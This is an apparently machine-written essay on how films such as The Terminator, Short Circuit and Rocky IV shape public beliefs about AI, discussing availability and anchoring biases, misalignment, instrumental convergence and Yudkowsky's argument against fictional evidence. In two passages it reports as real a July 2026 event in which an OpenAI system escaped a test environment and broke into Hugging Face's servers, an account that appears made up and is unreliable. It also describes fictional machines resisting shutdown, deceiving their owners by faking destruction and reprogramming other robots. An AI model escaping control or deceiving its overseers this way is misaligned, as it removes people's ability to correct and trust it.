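# Film robots and fears of AI: the Terminator, Johnny 5, Rocky IV's robot and what they teach about machines

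## What it means to learn about machines from films

Films have shown audiences robots and thinking computers for about a hundred years, but programs that hold a conversation, write software and carry out tasks on their own reached the general public only in the 2020s. Many people therefore saw intelligent machines in films long before they used one, and news about artificial intelligence (AI) tends to remind them of those films. The film mentioned most often is *The Terminator* (1984), James Cameron's story of a military computer network, Skynet, that turns on humanity. By contrast, *Short Circuit* (1986) has Johnny 5, a friendly military robot that comes to life, and *Rocky IV* (1985) has a robot that keeps a boxer's brother-in-law company at home. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have argued for some twenty years over whether such portrayals help people judge real AI.

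A radio conversation from September 2026 shows how people use films to talk about real AI. After a week of warnings from AI company insiders, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow (2026) compared the killer-AI films on their minds in *Cineplexity*, a film segment on the American network NPR. Detrow had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He was worried about the growing role of AI in flying drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and said of this, "friends, we saw the movie". The rapper Snoop Dogg had reacted similarly three years earlier to warnings about AI from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped create its modern tools. In a recording played in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023), Snoop Dogg asks whether he is in a movie.

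People use films in several different ways at such a moment. Detrow used *The Terminator* to argue that Cameron showed us an AI with too much power seizes control and kills people, and that we should expect the same because we are now giving AI more power. He was partly joking (the transcript records the laughter). Taken seriously, though, the argument relies on a story instead of an observation, since all that happened in 1984 is that Cameron made a film. Events in a story are called fictional evidence when someone treats them as if they showed what would happen in the world, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a well-known essay against using them this way.

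Brumfiel, NPR's science correspondent, drew a looser lesson from his own choices, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014) and the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He was interested in how the builders meant well but still got consequences they had not intended. The films gave him a picture that made some outcomes easier to imagine than others, but he did not offer them as proof of anything. In psychology, a mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, used to predict what it will do. Knowing that a mental model came from a film does not tell you whether it is a good one.

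Films also give people words for talking about AI. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), a magazine review of the film, describes "Skynet" as a long-standing synonym for AI among people who know pop culture. When an AI system from the company OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, people began to call 22 July "Skynet Day". WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026) used the name but also assured readers that the films' Skynet "is not at hand", so people can clearly use the word without believing that Skynet is near.

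Researchers borrow from films too. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for "science fiction" and its variant spellings. They found the term in 83 papers and judged 31 of those mentions trivial. Of the other 52 papers, 21 named a particular work or writer, including *Terminator* and *Star Wars*. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that names a film without using the words "science fiction". A 2009 paper on conflict between people and artificial agents adapts HAL's "I'm sorry, Dave" for its title.

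### How a film gets into a judgement

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes several shortcuts people use to guess how likely something is. One of them, availability, is judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then said whether it had more men or more women. They wrongly picked whichever sex had the more famous names. Similarly, someone who can recall a dozen scenes of robots shooting people, but none of a program wrongly refusing a loan, will tend to think the shooting is more likely.

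Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. When people have no examples to recall, they judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The median guess was 70 for committees of two, which are easy to imagine, and 20 for committees of eight, which are harder. The correct answer is 45 for both, since every choice of two members leaves a group of eight. They argued that people judge danger the same way. An expedition seems very risky once someone has vividly described what could go wrong, while risks that nobody can picture are left out of the estimate.

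In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner, who writes on international relations, applied the availability heuristic to the AI warnings of spring 2023. The world has rarely come close to ending, and even more rarely because of a new technology, so people looking for examples think of films. Drezner was surprised only that people do not bring up the Terminator more often. This convincingly explains why the film comes to mind, but it does not show that the film changes anyone's estimate of the danger. Testing that would require experiments on viewers.

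Anchoring is the error of starting from a given value and adjusting too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. Similarly, someone thinking about robots might start from the Terminator, take away the time travel and the metal skeleton, and stop at a machine that still hates people. Applying anchoring to film robots stretches the idea somewhat, because the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) ties it mainly to numerical prediction. If the stretch is fair, people's starting points matter, and these vary by country. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of workshops in 2017 and 2018, describes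 the Terminator as many British news outlets' preferred image for stories about AI safety. In Japan, the usual figure is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

Tversky and Kahneman report a study by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, rather than on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws are the worse bet, because 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the single draw. People anchor on the 0.9 and do not adjust down far enough. A film plot also depends on several events all happening. Somebody has to build the network and give it weapons, and then it has to turn on its makers and defeat them. A viewer who finds each step believable will probably overestimate the likelihood of the whole plot.

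People tend to underestimate the chance of an event that can happen in any one of many ways. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10 percent red is about 0.52, yet people preferred a bet with a 0.50 chance. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, overestimate the chance of one detailed story of AI disaster and underestimate the chance that something goes wrong in a way no film has shown.

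Cultivation is a slower process, in which repeated exposure to media shapes what people believe about the world. The communications researcher George Gerbner proposed it from his studies of American television. Heavy viewers of violent programmes, for instance, may come to think the world more dangerous than it is. Similarly, a person who has watched robots turn on their makers for thirty years may come to expect robots to turn on people, without having any one film in mind. Claims of this sort about AI are common. Reynolds (2023) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Terminator films had helped shape public perceptions of AI for almost 40 years. Popsicule's *From Jurassic Park to dreams of AI doom, pop culture shapes science* (2026), a post on an Australian National University blog, extends the influence to what scientists choose to research. Both claims are plausible,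 but neither is a measurement. Cultivation is also hard to establish in general, because people who already find the world frightening may choose different things to watch.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, motives or thoughts to something that is not human, as when someone sees a warehouse robot stop to let a worker pass and thinks it polite. Films strongly encourage this. The Royal Society gives three reasons why imagined AI so often takes human form. People, at least in the West, regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they model other intelligent beings on themselves. Writers imagine the machines doing human jobs. And film and television need bodies on the screen, usually those of actors. The third reason may matter most here, since audiences sympathise with a robot, or fear it, partly because they are watching a person act.

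### Words for the real systems

The AI systems in the news since 2023 are mostly language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write by producing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training gets it to answer questions and follow instructions.

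An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The agent has no body, and there is little to show on film.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt could learn to face the wall. The robot would have no malice toward anyone, and it would be doing well by the only standard its makers gave it.

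Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. A robot that sorts mail and a robot that waters plants have different purposes, but neither can finish its job if someone switches it off. If either were capable enough to plan around that, it would have a reason to prevent shutdown. The argument doesn't assume that the machine hates anyone or has a moment of awakening. How far it applies to any actual system has to be tested.

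### Film machines before 1980

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and sold around the world as cheap workers, until they revolt and kill every human but one. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) put a metal robot on the screen. Its inventor gives it the likeness of a woman the workers trust and sends it out to mislead them. In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, the critic Bob Mondello describes the film robots before 1968 as "generally robots doing someone else's bidding", and HAL as a real shock to audiences. HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), lip-reads two astronauts who plan to shut down some of its functions. It casts one of them adrift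 and refuses to let the other back in, because it considers the mission too important to put at risk. Two years later, the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) tried to take over the world. Mondello's distinction fits cinema better than the stage, since Čapek's robots had rebelled for themselves half a century earlier. But they revolted as workers, whereas HAL kills in order to do its job, which is much closer to instrumental convergence.

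### Two ways to go wrong

Films can make people fear AI. The Royal Society worried that talk of implausible humanoid robots crowds out existing problems that make poor stories, such as bias and loss of privacy. It also worried that such talk might lead governments to regulate the wrong thing or the public to reject something useful. Mondello noticed a similar gap in the films, since Hollywood had not imagined AI making undergraduate writing courses unteachable.

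A person can also dismiss AI danger because it resembles films. Drezner was responding to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided the people concerned with AI safety into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Tversky and Kahneman use the term representativeness for judging what class a thing belongs to by what it resembles. In their example, people take Steve, a shy and tidy man, for a librarian even though there are far more farmers than librarians. Similarly, a warning about a machine that escapes its makers' control sounds like a film, so people treat it as fiction and don't look at the reasons behind it. Some researchers had been giving such warnings for years when OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was real, even though it resembled a film enough for people to name it after one.

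## Three film robots of the 1980s: the Terminator, Rocky IV's robot and Johnny 5

*The Terminator* has two machines, and someone who compares a news story to the film could mean either. Skynet is a military computer network that the audience never sees. The Terminator is a humanoid killer that Skynet sends from 2029 back to 1984. They are easy to confuse, but they have different jobs and behave as they do for different reasons. *Rocky IV* and *Short Circuit*, which reached cinemas within the next nineteen months, have robots that treat people far better, which raises the question of where their good behaviour comes from.

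### Skynet and the Terminator

Everything the 1984 audience learns about Skynet comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from the future to protect Sarah Connor, a waitress whose son will lead the human resistance against the machines. Reese explains that Skynet ran America's defence computers, and that the military connected it to everything and trusted it completely. Then, in his words, "they say it got smart". It decided that all people were a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. Reese grew up after the war, so he knows about its origins only from what others told him.

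The attempt to switch Skynet off first appears in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed gives a fuller history than Reese did. Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds Skynet, first puts its computers into stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. It learns fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States.

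Skynet's motive changes somewhat between the two films. In the 1984 film, Reese says only that it judged people dangerous. In the 1991 sequel, it attacks because people are about to switch it off. That is much closer to instrumental convergence, since a defence system can't defend anything after a shutdown, but the fit is still poor. A Skynet that cared about its job would hardly have started a war that destroyed the country it was defending. Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, never explain what it wanted to stay alive for. They give the exact minute it became self-aware (2:14 in the morning) and leave the audience to assume that a self-aware computer will want to live and will kill to do so.

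In a list of films about AI, WTOP retells Cameron's two *Terminator* films as one story, in which Skynet becomes sentient, people try to pull the plug and a nuclear war follows. This is probably the version most people remember. The list also describes a world "leading inevitably to AI rule", which is an odd conclusion to draw from these films, because *Terminator 2* ends with the heroes destroying Cyberdyne's research and Sarah feeling hopeful about the future for the first time. Cameron had written a happier last scene, with children playing in a park in 2029, but dropped it because he wanted to leave the struggle open. *Terminator 3* (2003), which he didn't direct, made the war something people could only postpone. Cameron has encouraged people to treat the story as a forecast, though, and WTOP quotes him saying he "warned you guys in 1984".

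The stealth bombers get much less attention than Skynet's awakening. Cyberdyne's earlier computers fly them without a fault, and that good record persuades the military to trust Skynet, a new system, with a far more dangerous job. This doesn't require anyone to be stupid or the machine to be conscious. When Detrow, on NPR, compared *The Terminator* to the growing role of AI in flying drones, this part of the story fitted his worry best.

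The humanoid Terminator is a simpler machine. Skynet built its kind to pass for human, with living tissue over a metal skeleton, and sent this one to kill Sarah before she could have her son. It doesn't know which Sarah Connor is its target, so it looks up the addresses of women with that name and starts killing them. It chooses its methods but not its target, and nothing that happens in the first film changes its behaviour. It follows Sarah until she crushes it in a hydraulic press.

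Cameron worked out the Terminator's attitude to people before he had a finished script. In his treatment, a prose outline of the film, the newly arrived Terminator meets three young toughs and tells one of them, "without inflection", that his clothes will fit. It strikes him in the throat. The leader slashes the Terminator's throat with a switchblade, and it glances at the blood on its chest "without apparent concern" before killing him with one punch. The third man is already undressing. The Terminator attacks because it needs clothes, not out of anger, and it doesn't value the men's lives enough to hesitate.

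That indifference is a more interesting idea than hatred, but an audience could easily miss it while watching Arnold Schwarzenegger, a champion bodybuilder, walk through gunfire. Cameron began with a fever dream about a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion with kitchen knives, and he took the slasher film *Halloween* (1978) as a model. The machine's relentlessness comes more from horror films than from anything he knew about computers. Cameron said that casting Schwarzenegger made "no sense whatsoever", because a machine built to infiltrate human hideouts shouldn't stand out. He kept the choice because audiences don't mind something unlikely if it works on screen.

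In *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger plays another machine of the same model, which the resistance has reprogrammed to protect Sarah's son, John, and to obey him. John orders it not to kill, so it shoots people in the legs instead. Later it changes in a way that no one ordered, because Cameron and Wisher gave it the ability to learn and to develop emotions. It picks up slang and gestures from John. At the end it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel, because someone could use its processor to build Skynet. In a scene that Cameron restored for a longer version, the machine explains that Skynet sets such processors not to learn when they work alone, so Sarah and John have to open its head and change the setting.

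Someone who knew only the humanoid robot in the Terminator sequel could reasonably conclude that a robot serves whoever programmed it last, which would be a useful belief, though not a comforting one. But the expectation people usually take from the films is based on Skynet, a computer that becomes intelligent enough to be aware of itself and then turns on everyone.

### Paulie's robot and the man who operated it

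In *Rocky IV*, the boxer Rocky Balboa fights a Soviet champion in Moscow. The film's robot has nothing to do with the fight. It is Rocky's birthday present to his brother-in-law, Paulie. According to *Paulie's Robot*, an article in the fan encyclopedia Rocky Wiki, Rocky gives it to him because Paulie is lonely and has no friends outside the family. In the story the robot understands what it sees and hears, answers when people talk to it, and seems to want nothing for itself.

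Paulie dislikes the robot at first. He grows fond of it, particularly after he changes its settings to give it a female voice, according to Trench in *The Heartwarming True Story Behind Rocky IV's Robot*. The film website ScreenCrush, which describes the robot as Paulie's servant, calls the new voice breathy and sees no reason for it. CBR's *Movie Legends Revealed* says that the robot is female in one scene and in love with Paulie.

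If Trench is right, Paulie changed a setting, and a new voice doesn't give a machine new feelings. Yet a soft voice and some attention are enough for a viewer to describe the robot as a woman in love, and Paulie responds to it in much the same way. The scene is a joke about anthropomorphism, but the people laughing at it anthropomorphize the robot too.

Unlike *The Terminator*, these scenes could lead a viewer to expect a robot that would come to the house, keep a lonely person company, and become whatever its owner wanted. /Film's *The Heartwarming Reason Why Sylvester Stallone Added Rocky IV's Weirdest Element* jokes that people expected to buy one for their difficult relatives, and got robots that clean floors. Gizmodo's *Your 80s Robot Butler Dreams Just Came True* says that children who saw the film "desperately wanted one". That is surely an exaggeration, but it was understandable for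 a child to want one, because the robot on the screen was a real machine that moved and talked.

The robot in *Rocky IV* was called Sico and came from International Robotics, a New York company. A press article in MetaFilter's *HAPPY BIRTHDAY PAULIE* (2018), an online discussion of the robot, describes it as "designed, controlled and voiced" by the company's founder, Robert Doornick, who spoke for it in public. The discussion also lists the robot's other engagements, including the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*, a White House dinner with Ronald Reagan and a tour with the singer James Brown.

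The operator of a robot like this stays out of sight or blends into the crowd, where he can see and hear the person talking to the robot. He steers it by radio and speaks into a microphone, and a loudspeaker in the robot plays his words. Millenia, a later robot from Doornick's company, has a wireless controller that Gizmodo calls discreet. Researchers use the same trick to find out how people would respond to a machine that nobody can build yet. They call it the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain.

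Sico fools people because their reasoning is nearly sound. If you ask a question and get a sensible, well-timed answer, something has understood you. Usually you know who it was, because you can see the person or know you're on the telephone. With Sico you see only the robot, so you correctly infer that a mind is involved but assume it is inside the machine. In the film, the audience is also supposed to believe that Paulie's robot acts on its own, and knowing about Doornick doesn't spoil that any more than knowing about Schwarzenegger spoils the Terminator.

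People's memories of the robot aren't reliable either. One man in the MetaFilter discussion was sure it was inflatable, like a pool toy with motors attached, until he saw the pictures. This is only one lighthearted comment, but the film was 33 years old by then, and many people's ideas about robots must rest on memories about that old.

Sylvester Stallone, who wrote, directed and starred in the film, had a personal reason for including Sico. His son Seargeoh is autistic, and Doornick told an interviewer in 2014 that the family contacted him after seeing the robot on television with autistic children. Doornick believes robots can sometimes reach such children better than people can. According to Trench, Stallone and his son both loved the robot when they met it, so Stallone offered it a part.

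Accounts of what Sico was for don't quite agree. ScreenCrush calls it a teaching tool for autistic children, while Trench says that Doornick created it to befriend the lonely. Computer History Museum's *"SICO" robot with a man in a wheelchair* (1985), a publicity photograph from about 1985, shows it holding an old man's hand in a hospital corridor, above the company's address and telephone number. The photograph is an advertisement, and none of these sources measures what the robot did for anyone. The idea is still reasonable, since a child who finds faces difficult may well talk more easily to a machine with a simple one. But if Sico helped, it did so by letting a child talk to Doornick, so we learn very little from it about a robot that nobody operates, like Paulie's in the film.

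Stallone's recut of the film, *Rocky IV: Rocky vs. Drago* (2021), has no robot in it. He had announced beforehand that the robot was going to the junkyard forever, and ScreenCrush's comparison of the two versions lists its removal as the most significant cut. Doornick argued, according to an *Empire* report relayed by the radio station 98.7 The Bomb, that upsetting the robot's fans brought publicity. He also argued that the cut saved money, because Sico belongs to the Screen Actors Guild and earns royalties, which he said go to him. Doornick had money at stake and was guessing at Stallone's motives. The robot may have been cut because it was too silly for the recut, which is more serious and drops other light scenes, such as Rocky's wedding anniversary.

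### Number 5 and the lightning

Three years after *WarGames*, John Badham directed *Short Circuit*. Its makers wanted to explore how people would react to a living robot, and they assumed that nobody would believe in it at first. We see the robot come to life near the beginning, so we know that everyone who doubts it is wrong, and we spend the rest of the film waiting for them to realize it.

NOVA Laboratory has built five robots to fight for the American military in the Cold War. Their designer, Newton Crosby, would rather find peaceful uses for them. The robots destroy tanks and test dummies in a demonstration. Afterwards, lightning scrambles Number 5's program, and it wanders off and meets Stephanie Speck, who looks after stray animals. She takes it for an alien and invites it in. It wants "input", meaning anything it can learn, and it goes through her books and watches her television.

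Then it lands on a grasshopper by accident and crushes it. Number 5 wants Stephanie to put the insect back together, and she has to explain that she can't. It works out that NOVA means to take it apart, that this would be the same thing, and that it doesn't want this to happen. So far the story is fairly careful. The robot learns a fact about death, applies the fact to itself and starts avoiding the people who want to dismantle it. (Why a scrambled weapon should care whether it exists is a question the writers skip, just as Cameron and Wisher skip it with Skynet.)

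Number 5 then takes a much larger step and refuses to kill anyone. When Crosby finally talks to it, he asks why it ignored its program, and it replies that killing is wrong. Crosby agrees, but asks who told it so. "I told me", says Number 5. This reply rules out the possibility that it picked up its morals from Stephanie, who is kind to every creature she meets, or from television. NOVA programmed the robot to kill, the lightning scrambled that program and nobody wrote a better one, so its good values arrived along with its consciousness.

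In the film's defence, Number 5's fear of death could lead it to refuse to kill. It finds that it doesn't want to die, sees that others are in the same position and decides not to do to them what it fears for itself. People sometimes reason like this, but the argument only persuades someone who already cares about the others. A machine that dreaded death and cared for nobody could learn about death from the same grasshopper and decide to kill the people from NOVA before they killed it, which is more or less what Skynet does to humanity.

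Crosby's test doesn't show whether Number 5 is safe. He begins by explaining, sensibly, why a machine can't be alive. In an interview for U of T News' *Science at the Movies* (2013), the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith describes what he does next as a form of Turing test. In the original, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Crosby's version is looser. He shows Number 5 a blot of soup on folded paper, and after listing the ingredients it says that the blot looks like a butterfly. He tells it a joke, and eventually it laughs. Crosby is convinced that it is alive. But plenty of people who laugh at jokes have done terrible things, and a laugh is no evidence that an armed robot is safe. Crosby has tested only whether Number 5 is alive, but the film moves so smoothly from "it is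 alive" to "it is good" that the gap is easy to miss.

Three of the other robots are something like a control group, because they have the same design and program as Number 5 but were never struck by lightning. NOVA sends them to capture Number 5, and they do as NOVA intends until Number 5 gets at their controls and reprograms them to behave like the Three Stooges, a slapstick comedy act. So the writers use two theories of where a robot's goals come from. An ordinary robot has whatever goals the last person or robot to program it chose, while a conscious robot chooses its own goals and chooses well. Number 5 ran away rather than let NOVA take it apart and rebuild it, yet it reprograms three of its own kind without asking them, and the audience laughs because those three aren't alive.

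The robot mostly treats people kindly. It befriends Stephanie, and when her abusive former boyfriend comes to capture it for the reward, it dismantles his car. But it also kidnaps Crosby to make him listen, and it fakes its own destruction with a decoy built from spare parts. At the end it names itself Johnny 5 and drives off with Crosby and Stephanie to a ranch in Montana. Without the film's light tone, this would be a story about an armed military robot that escapes, evades the army and deceives its owners into thinking it was destroyed. Viewers forgive all of it because they know the robot means well, but nobody at NOVA has any way of knowing that.

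In her review, Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Short Circuit (1986)*, the roboticist Robin Murphy sets aside the lightning as a deus ex machina and considers the robot well designed. It runs on tracks, and its eyes appear to be a pair of cameras on a mount that can turn and tilt. Murphy considers its three-fingered hands a reasonable compromise between a simple gripper and a human hand, though they can do more than those of any commercial robot when she was writing. The robot resembles real ones from the 2000s, such as the Vecna BEAR and the Andros F6-A. She also approves of the opening titles, in which machines cut the parts, fit components to circuit boards and screw in the lenses, because the steps are basically correct.

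Murphy also gives the film some credit for its kitchen scene, in which Number 5 follows cooking directions literally and makes a mess. Written instructions leave out what the writer assumes everyone knows. A recipe that includes an egg doesn't mention removing the shell, and people fill that gap without noticing it. Programmers had been struggling with this problem long before 1986. The scene fits awkwardly with the rest of the film, though, because the same robot that needs the obvious steps of a recipe spelled out works out without help that killing is wrong.

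Murphy adds questions for parents to ask their children. One is whether Johnny 5 could convey emotions without the flaps over its eyes that move like eyebrows. Another is what a robot should learn from watching television, and how it would know what not to learn. The second is the better criticism of the film, whether or not she meant it as one, because Johnny 5 takes in everything within reach and keeps only the good parts, but the story gives it no way to tell which parts are good.

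McIlraith, who works on giving machines higher-level reasoning, recognised some of her research in the film. Number 5 diagnoses a fault in itself, rewires its own circuits and plans its escapes from NOVA's security chief. Her group studied automatic diagnosis, repair and planning. She also thought the writers had misjudged which tasks would be difficult. People expect robots to struggle with whatever humans find hard, she told U of T News, but more often than not the opposite is true. Some things the film's robots did easily were still impossible in 2013, while others they struggled with had become trivial. In her view, researchers by then worried less about whether a machine could be conscious and more about getting it to do things.

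Number 5 also had a human operator, a puppeteer who wore a suit with a sensor at each joint. The robot's arms and hands copied his movements, and he voiced it on set because Badham thought the other actors would respond more naturally to a robot that answered them. This was a more elaborate version of what Doornick did with Sico. The warmth and good timing that audiences saw in both machines were real, and came from the men operating them.

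### The same awakening, twice

Skynet and Number 5 begin in nearly the same situation. Both are American military machines that become aware without anyone intending it, and both resist people who want to shut them down. Skynet then kills most of humanity, while Number 5 makes friends and moves to Montana. Neither film explains why awareness should lead to one outcome rather than the other. The writers chose what the plot needed, so neither film is evidence of how a conscious machine would behave. A machine in these films can also be dangerous without choosing to be hostile. The humanoid Terminator of 1984 is as dangerous as anything in them, and it only carries out its orders.

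People bring up the Terminator much more than the other two robots, and ticket sales can't explain why. *Rocky IV* earned about $300 million worldwide, nearly four times as much as *The Terminator*, and *Short Circuit* was reportedly the most rented home video of 1987. Many people have seen Paulie's robot, but it is a birthday present that keeps him company in a boxing film, so they don't think of it when someone warns that AI is dangerous.

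| | The Terminator (1984) | Paulie's robot (1985) | Johnny 5 (1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Skynet's orders; in the 1991 sequel, the resistance's programming and John's orders | Its owner's requests and settings | Itself, after the lightning |
| Body | Living tissue over a metal skeleton; Skynet itself stays off screen | A bulky machine with arms and a changeable voice | Tracks, camera eyes and three-fingered hands |
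| Autonomy | Chooses its methods but not its target | Acts alone in the story; Doornick operated the real machine | Chooses its goals and its methods; a puppeteer operated the real machine |
| Attitude to people | Indifferent; protective in the sequel | Obedient and attentive | Friendly, and refuses to kill |
| Expectation left behind | A machine that becomes aware will turn on people (this comes from Skynet) | A home robot will be good company and suit its owner | A machine that becomes conscious will also be good |

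## The case against reasoning from films, 2004 to 2016

By the 2000s, people who worried about advanced AI were objecting to the use of robot stories as evidence. An early target was the reassuring Three Laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his fiction. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey people unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that wanted to create humane AI, announced a website criticising the laws. Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, complained that people often took the laws seriously as a way to guide future AI.

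Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* begins with the most obvious problem, that Asimov made up the laws to drive his plots. Those plots are nearly always about robots that go astray despite trying to follow the laws, so anyone who offers the Three Laws as a safeguard is relying on stories in which they repeatedly fail.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, made the general argument in a 2007 essay, which starts with a conversation he kept having. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies", or the same about Asimov's robots or *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep people in capsules. He would answer that he tried to "avoid the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence". Some people laughed, and others defended the example.

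People who reasoned from films had a decent defence. Science fiction writers had already put some work into imagining the future, so their stories seemed a reasonable place to start, and nobody was claiming that the films were true. Yudkowsky replied first that writers choose events to suit the story. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than human heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

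Yudkowsky didn't think a careful viewer could correct for that just by assuming that heroes win less often than they do on screen, because a story has no probabilities in it. A forecaster can say that the stock market has a 60 percent chance of going up, but a novelist has to make it go up or down. To show how odd a story with probabilities would be, he wrote a scene in which a man boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. One reader had tried writing a story by the rules of a role-playing game, to make it more surprising. Yudkowsky answered that rolling a die and announcing that the market will fall doesn't help, because it leaves out the 60 percent chance of a rise, which was the forecast.

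Someone who asks whether AI will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has also skipped most of the work needed to single out that scenario. Yudkowsky measured that work in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the remaining possibilities. He called the capsules a 100-bit proposition and said that the person asking about them lacks the first 98 bits. The numbers are only illustrative, but 98 of the 100 halvings would leave just four possibilities, and choosing among four is easy. Nearly all the difficulty lies in narrowing the possibilities that far, and people who take the scenario from the film haven't done that.

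The film then affects what people talk about. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot child, as though those were the choices. People who start from *The Matrix* wonder who will win the war between humans and machines. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind someone could build, or how much depends on the way the first ones are set up. Yudkowsky also expected films to anchor people's estimates. If glimpsing a single word can shift a judgement, he argued, a two-hour film should distort it far more. This is a reasonable guess, but he had not measured the effect of films.

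His best observation is that people remember *The Terminator* as a case that happened somewhere, and wonder whether it will happen again here. Nobody who had seen *Terminator 2* hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war, so viewers plainly don't take it for a prophecy. But if you say "suppose we build a very smart AI", someone will ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if asking about a war on another planet.

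Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology in the book but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating a fictional event as if it had happened. The example showed only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included a forecast.

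Fiction can still be weak evidence, because a writer's choices can reflect what the writer believes. Its strength depends on what the writer knows. Cameron got the Terminator from a fever dream, whereas *2001* had the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as an adviser, so *2001* might deserve slightly more weight. But that weight comes from Minsky's knowledge, and reading what he wrote about AI would be simpler than guessing which scenes he influenced.

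Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that they stop people from using their own imaginations. This seems truer of someone who knows one story than of someone who knows a hundred. One commenter on the essay said that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they have never come across another version. But another pointed out that we remember the writers who were right, such as Arthur C. Clarke with his communications satellites, and forget the ones who wrote about space pirates steering by slide rule.

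Some people have since tried to write more realistic stories. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a list kept by a research group, includes drafts that readers can comment on, particularly where they find something unrealistic. These comments can help a writer remove a silly event that was added for excitement. But the improved story still has only one ending, so it can't show how likely different outcomes are.

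### Five conditions

A story of AI disaster might need five things to happen: an army connects a computer network to its weapons, the network ends up with a goal nobody intended, its operators notice and decide to shut it down, the network finds out, and it strikes before they can. If each has a probability of one half and they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability of the whole plot is (1/2)^5, or 1/32, about 3 percent.

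The story won't seem only 3 percent likely to someone watching the film. Each new event makes sense of the one before it, so the story seems more real as it goes on, although every addition halves its probability. In *Burdensome Details*, a companion to the essay on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people made this mistake with only two events. In one experiment in 1981, 68 percent of people thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. That can't be right, because any future in which he does both is also one in which he supports unwed mothers.

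Professional forecasters did no better in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations, and gave systematically higher figures. No forecaster saw both questions, so none could notice the contradiction. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe, even though the first question covered a break for any reason.

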